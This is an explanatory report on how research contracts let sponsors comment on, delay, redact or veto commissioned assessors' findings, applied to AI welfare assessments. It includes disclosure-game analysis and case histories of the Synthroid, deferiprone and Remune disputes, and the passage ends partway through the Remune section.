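# Publication rights of commissioned assessors and developer review of their findings

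## How a contract can control what a commissioned assessor publishes

A company that develops an AI model may commission outside researchers to study whether the model could be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure or distress. The company gives the researchers access to the model under a contract, which may let the company read the draft before publication. This may be harmless. For example, the company may notice that the researchers tested the wrong version of the model, and they can then correct the error. But if the contract also forbids publication without the company's consent, the company's lawyers may stop the draft from being published. People who have not seen the contract cannot tell which of these terms applied, whether or not a report is published.

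Drug trials, food research and studies of social media have raised the same problem, and the same terms apply to all of them. A commissioned assessor is an outside person or organization that studies a product under an agreement with its maker, whether paid or unpaid. The sponsor is the party that commissions or permits the study, which for an AI model is the developer. The study in the example is an AI welfare assessment, which examines whether an AI system may have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how well it is doing.

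Publication terms are a narrower matter than independence. An assessor funded entirely by the sponsor can still have an unconditional right to publish, while an unpaid volunteer may have given up that right in exchange for access.

### Four rights over a draft

Sponsors can hold four kinds of direct right over a report, and these rights vary widely in strength. The sample clauses here are invented to show each right in its simplest form.

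The weakest form of control is a comment right, which lets the developer read a draft and respond but leaves the assessor to decide what to change. A clause might read: "The Assessor will send the Developer a draft 30 days before publication. The Developer may comment, and the Assessor will decide which changes to make." This gives the developer a chance to point out mistakes and time to prepare a public reply. However, an assessor who hopes for another contract may take the comments more seriously than the clause requires.

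A delay right lets the developer postpone publication for a stated period but not prevent it: "At the Developer's written request, the Assessor will wait up to 90 days before publishing." The delay can do harm if the developer releases the model during those 90 days, because a finding about the model's welfare would then reach the public after the decision it might have influenced.

A redaction right lets the developer remove specified kinds of information from the report. A contract might say, "The Developer may remove trade secrets, security details and personal data from the report, and nothing else." The words "and nothing else" allow the assessor to object when the developer strikes out an embarrassing paragraph that contains no secret. If the contract omits them, the two sides will argue about what counts as sensitive, and the developer knows far more than the assessor about its own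 secrets.

An approval right, also called a veto, bars the assessor from publishing anything without the sponsor's consent: "The Assessor will publish nothing about the study without the Developer's prior written consent." The sponsor need not give a reason for refusing, and it can also block publication by leaving the request unanswered.

Small drafting choices can move a mild right up this scale. If the assessor has to wait for the sponsor's comments and the contract sets no deadline for them, the sponsor can use a comment right to delay publication indefinitely. A redaction right becomes a veto if the contract defines confidential information to include "all results of the study". The opposite of a veto is guaranteed publication, a term under which the findings are published by a set date whatever they are.

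### Indirect controls

A contract that grants an assessor full freedom to publish can also contain terms that remove most of that freedom. The most common instrument is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. An NDA can restrict publication without mentioning it. Suppose an assessor concludes that a model's reports of distress come from a particular stage of its training, and the evidence is an internal training record. The assessor may be free to publish the conclusion but not the evidence for it. If the conclusion itself reveals what the record contains, the NDA lets the developer block publication of the conclusion too.

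A contract can also limit what an assessor publishes by giving the sponsor ownership of the data. A sponsor that owns the transcripts, scores and analysis files can refuse permission to reproduce them, or demand them back when the contract ends. The assessor can then offer only an opinion, which other researchers cannot check by reanalysing the material, and cannot go back to the material to answer the developer's criticisms.

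A termination clause lets the sponsor end the study early. The sponsor may want one for ordinary reasons, such as a budget running out or the developer withdrawing the model being studied. But if the sponsor can watch interim results and stop at will, it can end an unwelcome study before there is a finished report to block. A well-drafted contract can let the sponsor stop paying while the assessor keeps the right to publish what it has already found.

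Non-disparagement clauses forbid statements that would harm the sponsor's reputation. A true statement can do that, so an accurate report may breach the clause unless research findings are exempt. The clause can affect a report even if the sponsor never enforces it, because a small research group that expects a lawsuit from a large company has a strong reason to soften its wording before the sponsor sees a draft. No redaction mark will show readers where it did so.

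### Why sponsors ask for review

Review is still legitimate, because developers of AI models hold information whose release would harm them or others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, gives several reasons for caution in a report on outside safety assessments. It recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need, and it names training data and model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) as intellectual property to protect. It expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements. It also warns that detailed documents about a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them, which is a security concern unrelated to the developer's reputation.

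Some outside tests use versions of a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, and a transcript from such a test might contain instructions that should not be published. Privacy is another reason to restrict publication if the assessor has worked with conversations between the model and its users. Patents are a reason to delay it, because in many countries publicly describing an invention before its owner files an application can prevent the owner from getting a patent. Assessors also make mistakes, such as misreading documentation or testing a configuration that no customer uses. The Forum's report recommends repeated exchanges between reviewers and developers so that the developer can clarify complicated points.

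These reasons support fairly modest rights. A right to comment is enough to deal with factual errors, and a patent application needs only a delay of fixed length. Trade secrets, security details and personal data justify redaction, limited to items on a written list. None of these reasons seems to require a veto over the whole report.

A developer's best argument for a veto is that it cannot predict what an assessor will find, and a court cannot make a published secret confidential again. Without a veto, the developer might refuse to admit assessors at all, leaving the public with no study instead of a controlled one. This argument has some force for a company that has never let outsiders in, but it is weaker because the developer can remove the secret and let the rest be published. The Forum's report lists protocols for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information among the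 work the industry still has to do.

### What readers can infer from silence

According to what economists call the unravelling argument, a veto does little harm because sensible readers will see through it. Two 1981 papers state the argument precisely.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number, and he may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If he says that the box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller whose box isn't empty therefore gains by disclosing, and buyers learn the true number. Grossman found it remarkable that this holds even for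 a monopolist, who has no competitor to expose him.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. In equilibrium the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is full disclosure. In a variation, the buyer can absorb only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every missing item is no better than the worst one shown. Redaction resembles this variation, and readers can treat a redacted report with the same suspicion, provided they know how many tests the assessor ran.

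Applied to the AI model, this argument implies that if everyone knows a developer commissioned a welfare study and no report appears, readers should assume the findings were bad. The developer therefore gains nothing from the veto.

Milgrom himself pointed out the argument's weakest assumption, which is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can detect concealment. He suggested a more realistic model in which the amount of data the salesman holds is random and nobody can check it, but he left that model for others to develop.

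In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states the central idea in general form, which is that someone who has evidence can pretend to have none, and nobody can prove a lack of evidence. A developer that withholds a damning report therefore looks the same as one that never commissioned a study. Readers cannot punish the first without also punishing the second, so unravelling stops.

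The mathematics shows how far it stops. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the condition that Jung and Kwon derived in 1988 from Dye's idea. Let q be the probability that the sponsor has no result, μ the average result, and F(x) the probability that a result falls below x. With no cost of disclosure, the threshold t below which an informed sponsor stays silent satisfies

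q(μ − t) = (1 − q) × (the area under F up to t).

A sponsor whose result is t does equally well by publishing it or keeping quiet, so t is also the result readers expect when they see nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and sponsors prefer high scores. If every sponsor has a result (q = 0), the threshold is 0 and every result is published. If one sponsor in ten has no result, the others hide scores below about 24. If seven in ten have none, the others hide scores below about 46, which is nearly half of their results.

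Legitimate secrets also make a developer's silence harder to interpret. Bertomeu and colleagues treat every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that the sender knows and the audience can only guess. In Dye's case, that cost is either zero or infinite. A developer with a real trade secret faces a high cost, and readers who see no report cannot tell whether it was protecting the secret or burying the finding. The same paper reports that a substantial share of the news in a sample of managers' earnings forecasts was bad, so firms do sometimes volunteer bad news. This may not carry over to findings about AI welfare, since shareholders will eventually see earnings whether or not managers forecast them.

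### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the size of the effect easier to judge. Suppose that readers give a probability of 0.20 to the claim that a model has morally relevant states, meaning experiences or interests that matter morally. A study's result is "concerning" with probability 0.6 if the model has such states and 0.3 if it does not. Otherwise the result is "reassuring". This is a weak test, as any test of sentience would probably be at present. Suppose also that the developer wants readers to think that the model has no such states.

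| What the developer does | What readers see | Readers' belief |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes whatever the study finds | Reassuring report | 0.125 |
| Publishes whatever the study finds | Concerning report | 0.33 |
| Blocks every concerning report; the commission is public | Silence | 0.33 |
| Blocks every concerning report; commissions are secret and cover 30% of models | Silence | 0.22 |
| Edits half of concerning reports into reassuring ones | Reassuring report | 0.17 |

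Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have morally relevant states. If assessors study them all, they produce 360 concerning reports, 120 of them about models with such states, and 640 reassuring reports, 80 of them about models with such states. The probability that a model has such states is therefore 0.33 (120/360) if its report is concerning and 0.125 (80/640) if its report is reassuring. When the commissions are public and developers block every concerning report, the models with no published report are exactly the 360 with concerning ones. Readers therefore infer a probability of 0.33 for each of these models without seeing its report, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect.

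Now suppose developers secretly commission studies of 300 models picked at random and withhold the 108 concerning reports. Another 700 models have no published report because nobody studied them. That makes 808 models without a report, of which 176 have morally relevant states. A reader who reasons perfectly and sees no report would therefore put the probability of such states at 176 divided by 808, or about 0.22, barely above the initial 0.20. If developers secretly commissioned studies of 90% of models, the figure would be about 0.30, so secrecy protects developers less as studies become routine. For now, requiring developers to announce each commission would achieve much of what a ban on vetoes would, at least for readers who reason this way.

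Unravelling assumes that the seller cannot lie, and that assumption fails when a sponsor can edit a concerning report into a reassuring one. If developers edit half of the 360 concerning reports, readers see 820 reassuring reports, of which 140 are about models with morally relevant states. The probability that a model with a reassuring report has such states is then 0.17. If developers edited all 360, every report would be reassuring and the probability would stay at 0.20, so the studies would be worthless. These figures assume that readers know how common the editing is. Readers who trust the reports would wrongly lower their estimate to 0.125.

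The loss also falls on developers that behave well. Blocking a report leaves the published ones as informative as before, but editing makes them all less informative, because outside readers cannot tell the 640 honest reassuring reports from the 180 doctored ones. A developer that expects a good result therefore has a self-interested reason to give up control over the text, if it can show readers the contract.

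Secrecy also lets a developer mislead readers without editing a report. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender who starts out as ignorant as the audience and can gather information privately before speaking. A developer could do this by commissioning two separate studies and releasing only a reassuring one. If the two results are independent given the model's true condition, the probability that at least one is reassuring is 0.64 for a model with morally relevant states and 0.91 for a model without them. After seeing a reassuring report, a reader who knew about the practice would put the probability of such states at about 0.15, while a reader who thought there had been only one study would again put it at 0.125.

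### Whether people draw the inference

All of these figures assume that readers apply probability theory correctly to documents they have not seen. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this. In its laboratory game, a "sender" holds private information and either discloses or withholds it. A "receiver" then acts on that disclosure or on the sender's silence. The experimenters also collected both players' stated beliefs, which let them distinguish a sender who misjudges the audience from one who exploits it.

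Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The amount they withheld varied with how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, so withholding it was a sensible choice for senders.

A laboratory game differs greatly from a contract between a developer and a research group, and the players had no reputations to protect. But the game favoured the unravelling argument in one respect, because the sender had the information, as in a public commission. When a commission is secret, readers have a harder inference to make because they may not know that findings exist.

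The invented numbers show how much a sponsor can gain from such credulity. Suppose that the commission is public, the developer blocks every concerning report, and readers draw no conclusion from silence. Their belief that the model has morally relevant states falls to 0.125 in 64% of cases and stays at 0.20 in the other 36%, averaging about 0.15. Careful readers would average 0.20, which is the true share of models with such states. The veto has therefore lowered public concern by about a quarter without anyone publishing a false statement. Feedback might teach readers better, but it would have to come from someone who knew whether the AI model was sentient, and nobody knows that.

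## Synthroid and deferiprone: drug studies held back by contract clauses

Two disputes in the 1990s each began when a university researcher signed a drug company's contract without worrying about its secrecy clause, then got a result the company disliked. Both are unusually well documented because a journal editor and a committee of inquiry later examined the contracts and letters. In San Francisco, a clause requiring the sponsor's consent kept an accepted paper out of print for over two years. In Toronto, a manufacturer spent a year threatening a doctor over findings that mostly came from a study with no secrecy clause.

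### The Synthroid study

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. It had 85% of the American levothyroxine market in 1993, according to *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, which the consumer group Public Citizen sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1996. Other companies sold cheaper versions, but Synthroid's makers claimed that these were not bioequivalent, meaning that patients would not absorb the same amount of hormone at the same rate. The FDA had no approved standard for checking the claim.

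Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, wanted proof and approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It had reason to expect a favorable result, because Dong had published a letter in 1986 reporting that the hormone content of thyroid products varied widely, and had named Synthroid as one of two preferred brands.

Dong signed the contract in May 1988. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) by Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor, quoted the clause that caused the trouble. It made the study's data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". This gave Flint a right of approval with no deadline or exceptions. Dong told Rennie that she had assumed the clause was routine, and he confirmed that it was common.

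The University of California's rules prohibited the clause. They allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 more if it wanted to file a patent application. But until 1993 the university did not generally require central review of such contracts, and its lawyer heard about this one only after Dong had signed it.

The study compared Synthroid with one other brand and two generic versions. Each patient took all four in random order, for at least six weeks each. This crossover design compares each patient's results on the different pills, so differences between people cannot be mistaken for differences between pills. The main investigators and the statisticians did not know which pill a patient was taking. For each of three measures of thyroid hormone in the blood, the team compared total exposure, peak level and time to peak. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically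 significant difference.

Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997), in *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, reported ratios between 0.95 and 1.07, where 1 means two products performed identically. These ratios were well inside the FDA's general limits for pills. They concluded that most patients could switch between the four products.

### Boots's objections

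At the end of 1990, Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint. Boots's staff had visited the study about three times a year and raised only small problems, but the company now listed scores of faults in patient selection, the reliability of the blood tests and the statistics, among other things. Some of its complaints concerned procedures that the agreed protocol had not required. Boots also alleged ethical breaches, but did not respond when the university asked for specific allegations to investigate.

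In March 1994 a senior vice president of the company wrote to Dong, and to the chancellor, all the vice-chancellors and several department heads, arguing that the study should not be published. UCSF had already investigated twice and found only minor, easily corrected problems. One department chairman had called the company's conduct harassment. In August 1994 the university refused to suppress the paper, citing academic freedom.

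Two of the objections had some substance. A blood test cannot distinguish between hormone from a pill and hormone from the patient's own gland, so the company wanted to subtract each patient's starting level. Dong's group thought this inappropriate. Public Citizen explained that the gland almost stops working once a patient takes replacement hormone, so the subtraction removes hormone that is no longer there and can produce negative levels.

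The other objection concerned thyrotropin, the hormone that doctors monitor to see whether a patient's dose is right. Rennie conceded that although average levels were similar across the four products, individual levels differed, which might matter to a patient changing brands. A correspondent in a medical journal's *Letters to the Editor* (1998) calculated that 52% (11) of the 21 subjects with normal thyroid function at the outset lost control of it at some point after a switch. Doctors could reasonably have disagreed about what the study meant for their patients, but they had no paper from Dong's team to assess until 1997.

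### The withdrawal in January 1995

Dong's team submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994 and told the editors that Boots had been very critical of it. Five reviewers read it, the journal accepted it in November, and the editors scheduled it for 25 January 1995. On 13 January they received a letter from Dong withdrawing it because of "impending legal action" by Boots.

The university reversed its legal advice, although the contract had not changed since 1988. Its first lawyer on the matter had read the clause several times and told Dong that it would not prevent publication and that the university would defend her. His successor's office told her to withdraw the paper and said the university would not represent the authors if Boots sued. According to Public Citizen, a Boots research director had telephoned one of Dong's co-authors that autumn and threatened to sue. Boots vigorously denied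 making threats. The university also knew that a takeover of Boots's drug business was imminent, which raised the damages the company might claim if the paper hurt Synthroid's sales. The German chemical company BASF bought the business two months later for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

Rennie gave a fair account of both legal views. The view that prevailed was that Dong had broken university rules by signing the contract but was still bound by it, and that the university had no choice. The first lawyer thought that Flint had knowingly hired a university researcher with a duty to publish, and that a clause forbidding publication contradicted the purpose of the rest of the agreement.

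The university could have sought a declaratory judgment, in which a judge rules on what a contract means before anyone has breached it. When it suggested this to the researchers, they feared a long court case and thought they would still have to face any later lawsuit alone. Rennie's informed guess was that the company would probably not have sued at all if the university had backed the researchers, because of the bad publicity.

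### Reanalysis and publication

Boots had all of Dong's data. Later in 1995, two of its employees and an outside colleague published a 16-page reanalysis in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, a new journal. The lead author, Gilbert Mayor, was an associate editor there. They did not include or acknowledge the people who had done the study. They too found the products bioequivalent without the correction for starting levels, but "therapeutically inequivalent" with it. They also listed 18 major limitations of Dong's study.

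While the clause was in force, the only published account of the study was a hostile one by the sponsor's staff, and the researchers could not publish their own in reply. JAMA's editors couldn't discuss the dispute in public either, because their rules prohibited discussing unpublished papers.

Few outsiders knew that the study existed, so few could have drawn any conclusion from the fact that it was not published. In July 1995 Knoll told the FDA that it knew of no study, published or unpublished, that met the criteria for a proper test of bioequivalence. In the same letter, Knoll mentioned Dong's work only as Mayor's forthcoming paper and dismissed it as worthless. The FDA disagreed. In November 1996 it told Knoll that the company had broken federal law by misbranding Synthroid, and that Dong's undisclosed study was exactly the kind Knoll had said it did not know of.

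The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story in April 1996. Under pressure from the FDA, Knoll's president met UCSF's chancellor on 25 November 1996 and agreed not to block the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997, with its content unchanged from the 1995 proofs, alongside a letter of apology from Knoll, another letter objecting to the conclusions, and replies from the authors.

### What the delay cost

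Dong's team calculated that Americans would save $356 million a year if the other products replaced Synthroid. Public Citizen estimated that the delay had already cost at least $258 million at wholesale prices between 1993 and the spring of 1996. It assumed that prompt publication would have cut Synthroid's market share from 85% to 25%, roughly Valium's share a decade after its patent expired.

That assumption now looks much too optimistic. Managed Healthcare Executive's *The levothyroxine spectrum* gives a market share of 82% in May 2005, eight years after doctors could read the study. Public Citizen used the same figure in its *Testimony on Levothyroxine Sodium (Synthroid) Therapeutic Equivalence* to estimate that the country could still save $214 million a year, but admitted that such a change would probably take years. Patients' habits, doctors' loyalty and the company's marketing evidently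 had more influence than one paper. The suppression did cost the manufacturer more than $100 million, however, to settle class actions in which patients and insurers claimed that they had overpaid.

Rennie put the whole delay at about seven years. The consent clause directly caused the last 27 months. Before that, the company relied on criticizing the draft, and the researchers kept revising it in response.

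Better contract wording would probably have changed this outcome. Under the university's standard terms, Boots would have had 30 days to comment and no veto, so the second lawyer would have had no clause to defer to in January 1995. A deadline might also have shortened the four years of argument. Boots could still have attacked the study and reanalysed the data, but others could have read the paper it was responding to. The university already had suitable wording in its manual, but nobody was checking contracts against it.

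### Deferiprone: three studies and three contracts

Nancy Olivieri, a specialist in blood diseases at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, treated patients with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia that can require regular transfusions. The transfusions leave excess iron in the body, which damages the organs unless a drug removes it. The standard drug, deferoxamine, was so burdensome that some patients would not or could not keep taking it. Deferiprone, which patients take by mouth, had done well in a pilot study, and the Canadian manufacturer Apotex agreed to sponsor further trials.

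The fullest account of what followed is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie spent two years on the inquiry and established that Olivieri had signed three contracts with different secrecy terms.

| Study | Contract | Secrecy after the end of the contract | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
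| LA-01, a randomised comparison with deferoxamine | April 1993 | One year | Olivieri presented its results in December 1996 |
| LA-02, a one-year safety trial, mainly in Italy | June 1995, as a consultant | Three years | Neither of her warnings came from it |
| LA-03, the long-term continuation of the pilot study | October 1995 | No secrecy clause | Both of her warnings came from it |

The LA-01 contract barred the investigators from publishing anything unless Apotex first agreed in writing. The trial's protocol, or scientific plan, encouraged them to publish and allowed Apotex only to review their papers beforehand. The hospital's research ethics board approved the protocol without looking at the contract.

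The LA-03 protocol also let Apotex review papers, and the contract added nothing to that provision. Under its terms, the contract replaced any earlier agreement about those patients, so the secrecy terms of LA-01 could not apply to them.

The university later maintained that its policy would not have allowed the LA-01 clause. The inquiry found this untrue, because the policy had permitted a one-year ban since 1975. If Olivieri had submitted the contract for review, the university or the hospital would probably have approved it.

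### The dispute over the evidence

The best measure of whether such a drug is working is the concentration of iron in the liver. In January 1995 the annual measurements of six of the 21 patients in LA-03 had settled at higher levels than expected. By August there were ten worrying cases, and by early 1996 there were 12 out of 19, as Olivieri had left out two patients with a milder form of the disease. In six of these 12 patients, iron had stabilised above the desirable level of 7 milligrams per gram of liver. In three more it had stabilised above 15, a level associated with a greatly increased risk of complications and death, and in the other three it was rising. Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in many patients and that they had a right to know.

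Apotex interpreted the same figures differently. Michael Spino, its vice president, thought that about 75% of the patients were responding adequately. He pointed out that they had not kept to the standard treatment, so even a partial effect was worth having. The company accepted that some patients were responding poorly and wanted to study why, but it denied a general loss of response and thought a warning would mislead patients. It reported that doctors running its other trials saw no need to alert their own ethics boards. In July 1996 a panel of four experts favoured Apotex's interpretation.

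The panel's support was weaker than it looked. Apotex had chosen and paid its members, and one of them, Mary Corey, later said that the company had not given them up-to-date data. Another, Beatrix Wonke, belonged to an English team that reported in December 1996 that the drug kept iron at a safe level in only a minority of patients. Of the 17 patients her team tested after an average of 40 months, two had less than 7 milligrams of iron per gram and eight had more than 15. These results are good evidence that Olivieri was right about the first risk, though neither study could show which patients would benefit.

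The inquiry considered the scientific question secondary. In its view, an investigator who has reasonable grounds to believe there is a risk must tell the participants, who cannot otherwise give informed consent to continue. The investigator does not have to wait for the sponsor to agree or for other studies to confirm the risk. The chair of the hospital's ethics board took the same view in April 1996 and directed Olivieri to revise the patients' information forms.

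### Apotex's threats and their effect

Olivieri sent the new consent forms to the board and to Apotex on 20 May 1996. Four days later Apotex ended both Toronto trials and told the hospital to return its stock of the drug. The company warned Olivieri and her co-investigator, Gideon Koren, that it would pursue "all legal remedies" if they disclosed information without its written consent. In a telephone message, Spino said that Olivieri would face legal action if she told patients that the drug worked in only a minority of them. Soon afterwards, the company told the Canadian regulator that it had acted after problems that culminated in her wanting to put this in the consent form.

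In its warnings, Apotex cited the LA-01 contract and the two protocols but not the LA-03 contract, under which it had no right to keep the findings secret. For the next year, Apotex sent her or her lawyers about one warning a month.

Olivieri mostly went ahead regardless. By late July she had told the patients and the doctors treating them, and on 14 August she met the regulator. In December she presented results from both trials at a meeting of American haematologists. In a *BMJ* news story, *Report clears researcher who broke drug company agreement*, Spurgeon wrote that Olivieri had broken a confidentiality agreement. That is a fair description of what she did with the LA-01 results, but presenting the LA-03 results broke no such agreement.

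In February 1997 Olivieri and two colleagues reviewed liver samples from the former LA-03 patients and concluded that deferiprone might also be speeding up liver scarring. She told her patients immediately and the regulators three weeks later. After new warnings from Apotex, she withdrew reports submitted to conferences in Washington and Malta and took her name off a third report. She resubmitted the Malta report after learning that Koren and an Apotex employee were presenting papers there, based on her trial data, that called the drug safe and effective. At least one group in another country then began checking its own patients for scarring. If the threats had kept her away from Malta, those checks would have come later or not at all.

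The threats also affected people who agreed with her. Koren had taken his name off one of her conference reports in August 1996. He assured her and their lawyers that he supported the findings but said he was in no position to face Apotex in court. Apotex, meanwhile, believed he was on its side and continued to fund his research.

The greatest loss to science came from Apotex's right, under both contracts, to stop the trials. LA-01 needed 66 patients to compare the two drugs. When Apotex closed the Toronto site, it removed 59 of them, and the seven left in Montreal were too few for the comparison. Apotex refused its own expert panel's urging to restart the trials so that researchers could find out which patients benefited.

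### The university and the hospital

Olivieri's most important help came from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors. Its lawyers' role was to limit her personal liability, and some of their cautious advice delayed her. But by August 1996 she had persuaded the association to cover her if Apotex sued over her disclosures. Her lawyers argued that the public interest overrode any duty of confidentiality, but they never made the simpler argument that no such duty applied to LA-03.

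The university's dean of medicine arranged for Apotex to resume supplying the drug to patients who were benefiting, and he asked the company to stop threatening Olivieri. The company's letters continued, and the university took no further action to defend her until early 1999. For most of this period the university was discussing a large donation from Apotex. In the spring of 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals, and they suspended the talks only that autumn, after the dispute had become public. The prospective donation gave the university a strong reason not to confront Apotex when it should have, though the talks don't prove that money kept it quiet.

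The hospital did less. According to CAUT, it seems to have obtained no written legal opinion until October 1997, and then only on the LA-01 contract. A detailed look at the file in May 1996 might have uncovered the LA-03 contract and ended much of the argument. In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as director of its programme for inherited blood diseases and ordered her and three supporters not to discuss their concerns in public. After protests from scientists abroad and the faculty unions, the university's president mediated an agreement. The hospital restored her authority, withdrew the orders and promised, as it could have done in the summer of 1996, to pay her legal costs if Apotex sued her and the doctors' association would not cover them.

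### Two inquiries

The hospital had commissioned its own review in 1998 from Arnold Naimark, a former dean of medicine at another university. Olivieri and her supporters objected to the review's structure and the choice of reviewer, and declined to take part. Naimark concluded that Olivieri had failed to report the risk of liver scarring to the ethics board. The hospital used this finding to open proceedings against her.

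The 2001 inquiry reached the opposite conclusion, and documents support it on the main points of fact. Naimark believed that LA-03 had continued after May 1996, which would have given the ethics board authority over it, but the board's files contained notices, stamped 1 August 1996, that both trials had ended. Naimark also believed that the LA-01 contract governed LA-03, perhaps because nobody had given him the later contract. Part of his evidence came from Koren, who had been sending anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and her supporters and admitted it only after a DNA test identified him.

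Neither sponsor was neutral. CAUT had been helping Olivieri for almost a year before the inquiry began. *Questions of interest* (2002), by the editors of the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, described CAUT as about as disinterested as the hospital. The inquiry's judgments of motive therefore call for more caution than its findings on contracts and dates, which rest on documents.

Later decisions also favoured Olivieri. The hospital had referred its allegations against her to the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses the province's doctors, and CAUT reported in January 2002 that the college had cleared her. In *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002) reviewed decisions by three independent bodies and Naimark's commentary on their own report, and treated the matter as her exoneration.

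### Deferiprone's later approvals

Apotex applied for licences in several places in 1998, relying mainly on LA-02, a one-year trial that had not measured liver iron in every patient at the start. It told regulators that it had ended the Toronto trials mainly because Olivieri had compromised the data by violating the protocols. The inquiry did not rule on whether there had been serious violations, because a European court was considering the question. It did reject violations as the reason for ending the trials, since Apotex had given a different reason in 1996 and had continued to use the data in its own publications.

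European regulators granted deferiprone a restricted licence in 1999, and Olivieri challenged it in court. The FDA approved the drug in 2011 for thalassaemia patients whose existing treatment was not removing enough iron, and Canada followed in 2015. These decisions support Apotex's view that a partly effective drug could help people who had no good alternative. They don't show that Olivieri was wrong to warn patients, since a drug can be a reasonable second choice and still fail many of the people who take it.

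### Whether better wording would have protected Olivieri

Better contract wording alone would have helped less in the deferiprone case in Toronto than in the Synthroid case in San Francisco. Olivieri already had the wording a researcher would want for the LA-03 data, but Apotex threatened her anyway, and neither the hospital nor her own lawyers used that wording in her defence.

A better clause in the LA-01 contract would still have helped. Apotex would have had almost nothing to cite, and the lawyers might have backed Olivieri sooner. An express right to disclose risks would also have been harder to overlook than the absence of a ban. Even the existing clause may have been partly unenforceable. Daniel Soberman, a former dean of law at Queen's University in Ontario, advised the inquiry that the clause was void to the extent that it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a significant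 risk. He gave that opinion in 2000, four years after Olivieri needed it. The University of Toronto changed its policy in 2001 to prohibit clauses that could prevent researchers from disclosing risks.

Complete freedom to publish would not have affected Apotex's right to end the trials. A researcher could have published everything she knew in May 1996 and still lost the trial's patients, the drug supply and the chance to finish the comparison.

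## Remune and Project 259: results withheld without a veto

Researchers who have the right to publish may still have little to publish. Immune Response, a Californian drug company, refused to release the final data from a large HIV trial unless the researchers gave it a veto over their paper. The sugar industry's research foundation stopped paying for a rat experiment about 12 weeks before it was due to finish, and the results never appeared. Both sides of the HIV dispute argued their case in public, but the evidence on the rat experiment comes mainly from a few internal documents, which leave the foundation's motive in doubt.

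### The Remune trial

Remune was a killed form of HIV that doctors injected every 12 weeks into people who already had the virus, hoping to strengthen their immune response and slow progression to AIDS. In September 1995 the company signed agreements with James Kahn of UCSF, who chaired the study, and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard, its statistician. The trial enrolled 2,527 patients at 77 American centres and was the decade's largest randomised trial in people with HIV, according to UCSF (2000). Half the patients received Remune and half a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Most were also taking standard antiretroviral drugs.

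In May 1999 an independent data monitoring board recommended stopping the trial five months early. Remune had shown no clinical benefit and was unlikely to show any in the time left. i-Base's *HIV-1 Immunogen fails to extend HIV progression-free survival* (2000) reports that 53 patients in each group had died or developed an infection or cancer that marked the progression of the disease. There were 23 deaths in the Remune group and 19 in the placebo group.

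Immune Response gave a more hopeful account, announcing that Remune had significantly reduced the amount of virus in a subset of about 250 randomly chosen patients, whose blood doctors had tested every 12 weeks instead of every 24. It planned to seek approval for the drug based on such effects. Remune was its only late-stage product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%*, and the company had nothing on the market.

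### The company's terms for the data

Under the study's protocol, Kahn's team was to analyse the results. But in January 2000 the company said it would keep the final data and have its own consultant analyse them, according to UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000). When the researchers objected, the company offered them access on conditions that included a veto over publication. In a memo quoted in Morton's *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access* (2000), it required written approval of "the content, analysis, results and discussion" before publication. The company also wanted to approve any further analysis and to limit access to one year.

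The researchers refused and worked from the data that the monitoring board had seen. They estimated that these data included 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression, which was enough to report the main result. The missing data came from the patients' final visits, and Kahn said they could have revealed more about adverse reactions and about how patients on different antiretroviral drugs had responded.

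The company also refused to give Kahn the addresses of the investigators at the 77 sites, so he could not send the draft to all of them. It then complained that the investigators had not had a chance to review it. Its press release quoted John Turner, who had enrolled more patients than any other investigator and was "extremely disappointed" at being left out. Kahn could presumably have reached some of the investigators, but he thought it would be unfair to the rest to show the draft only to colleagues he knew.

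### The disputed subset

Kahn's paper did report on the subset. He refused only to add a figure showing the company's analysis, which used a different method from his.

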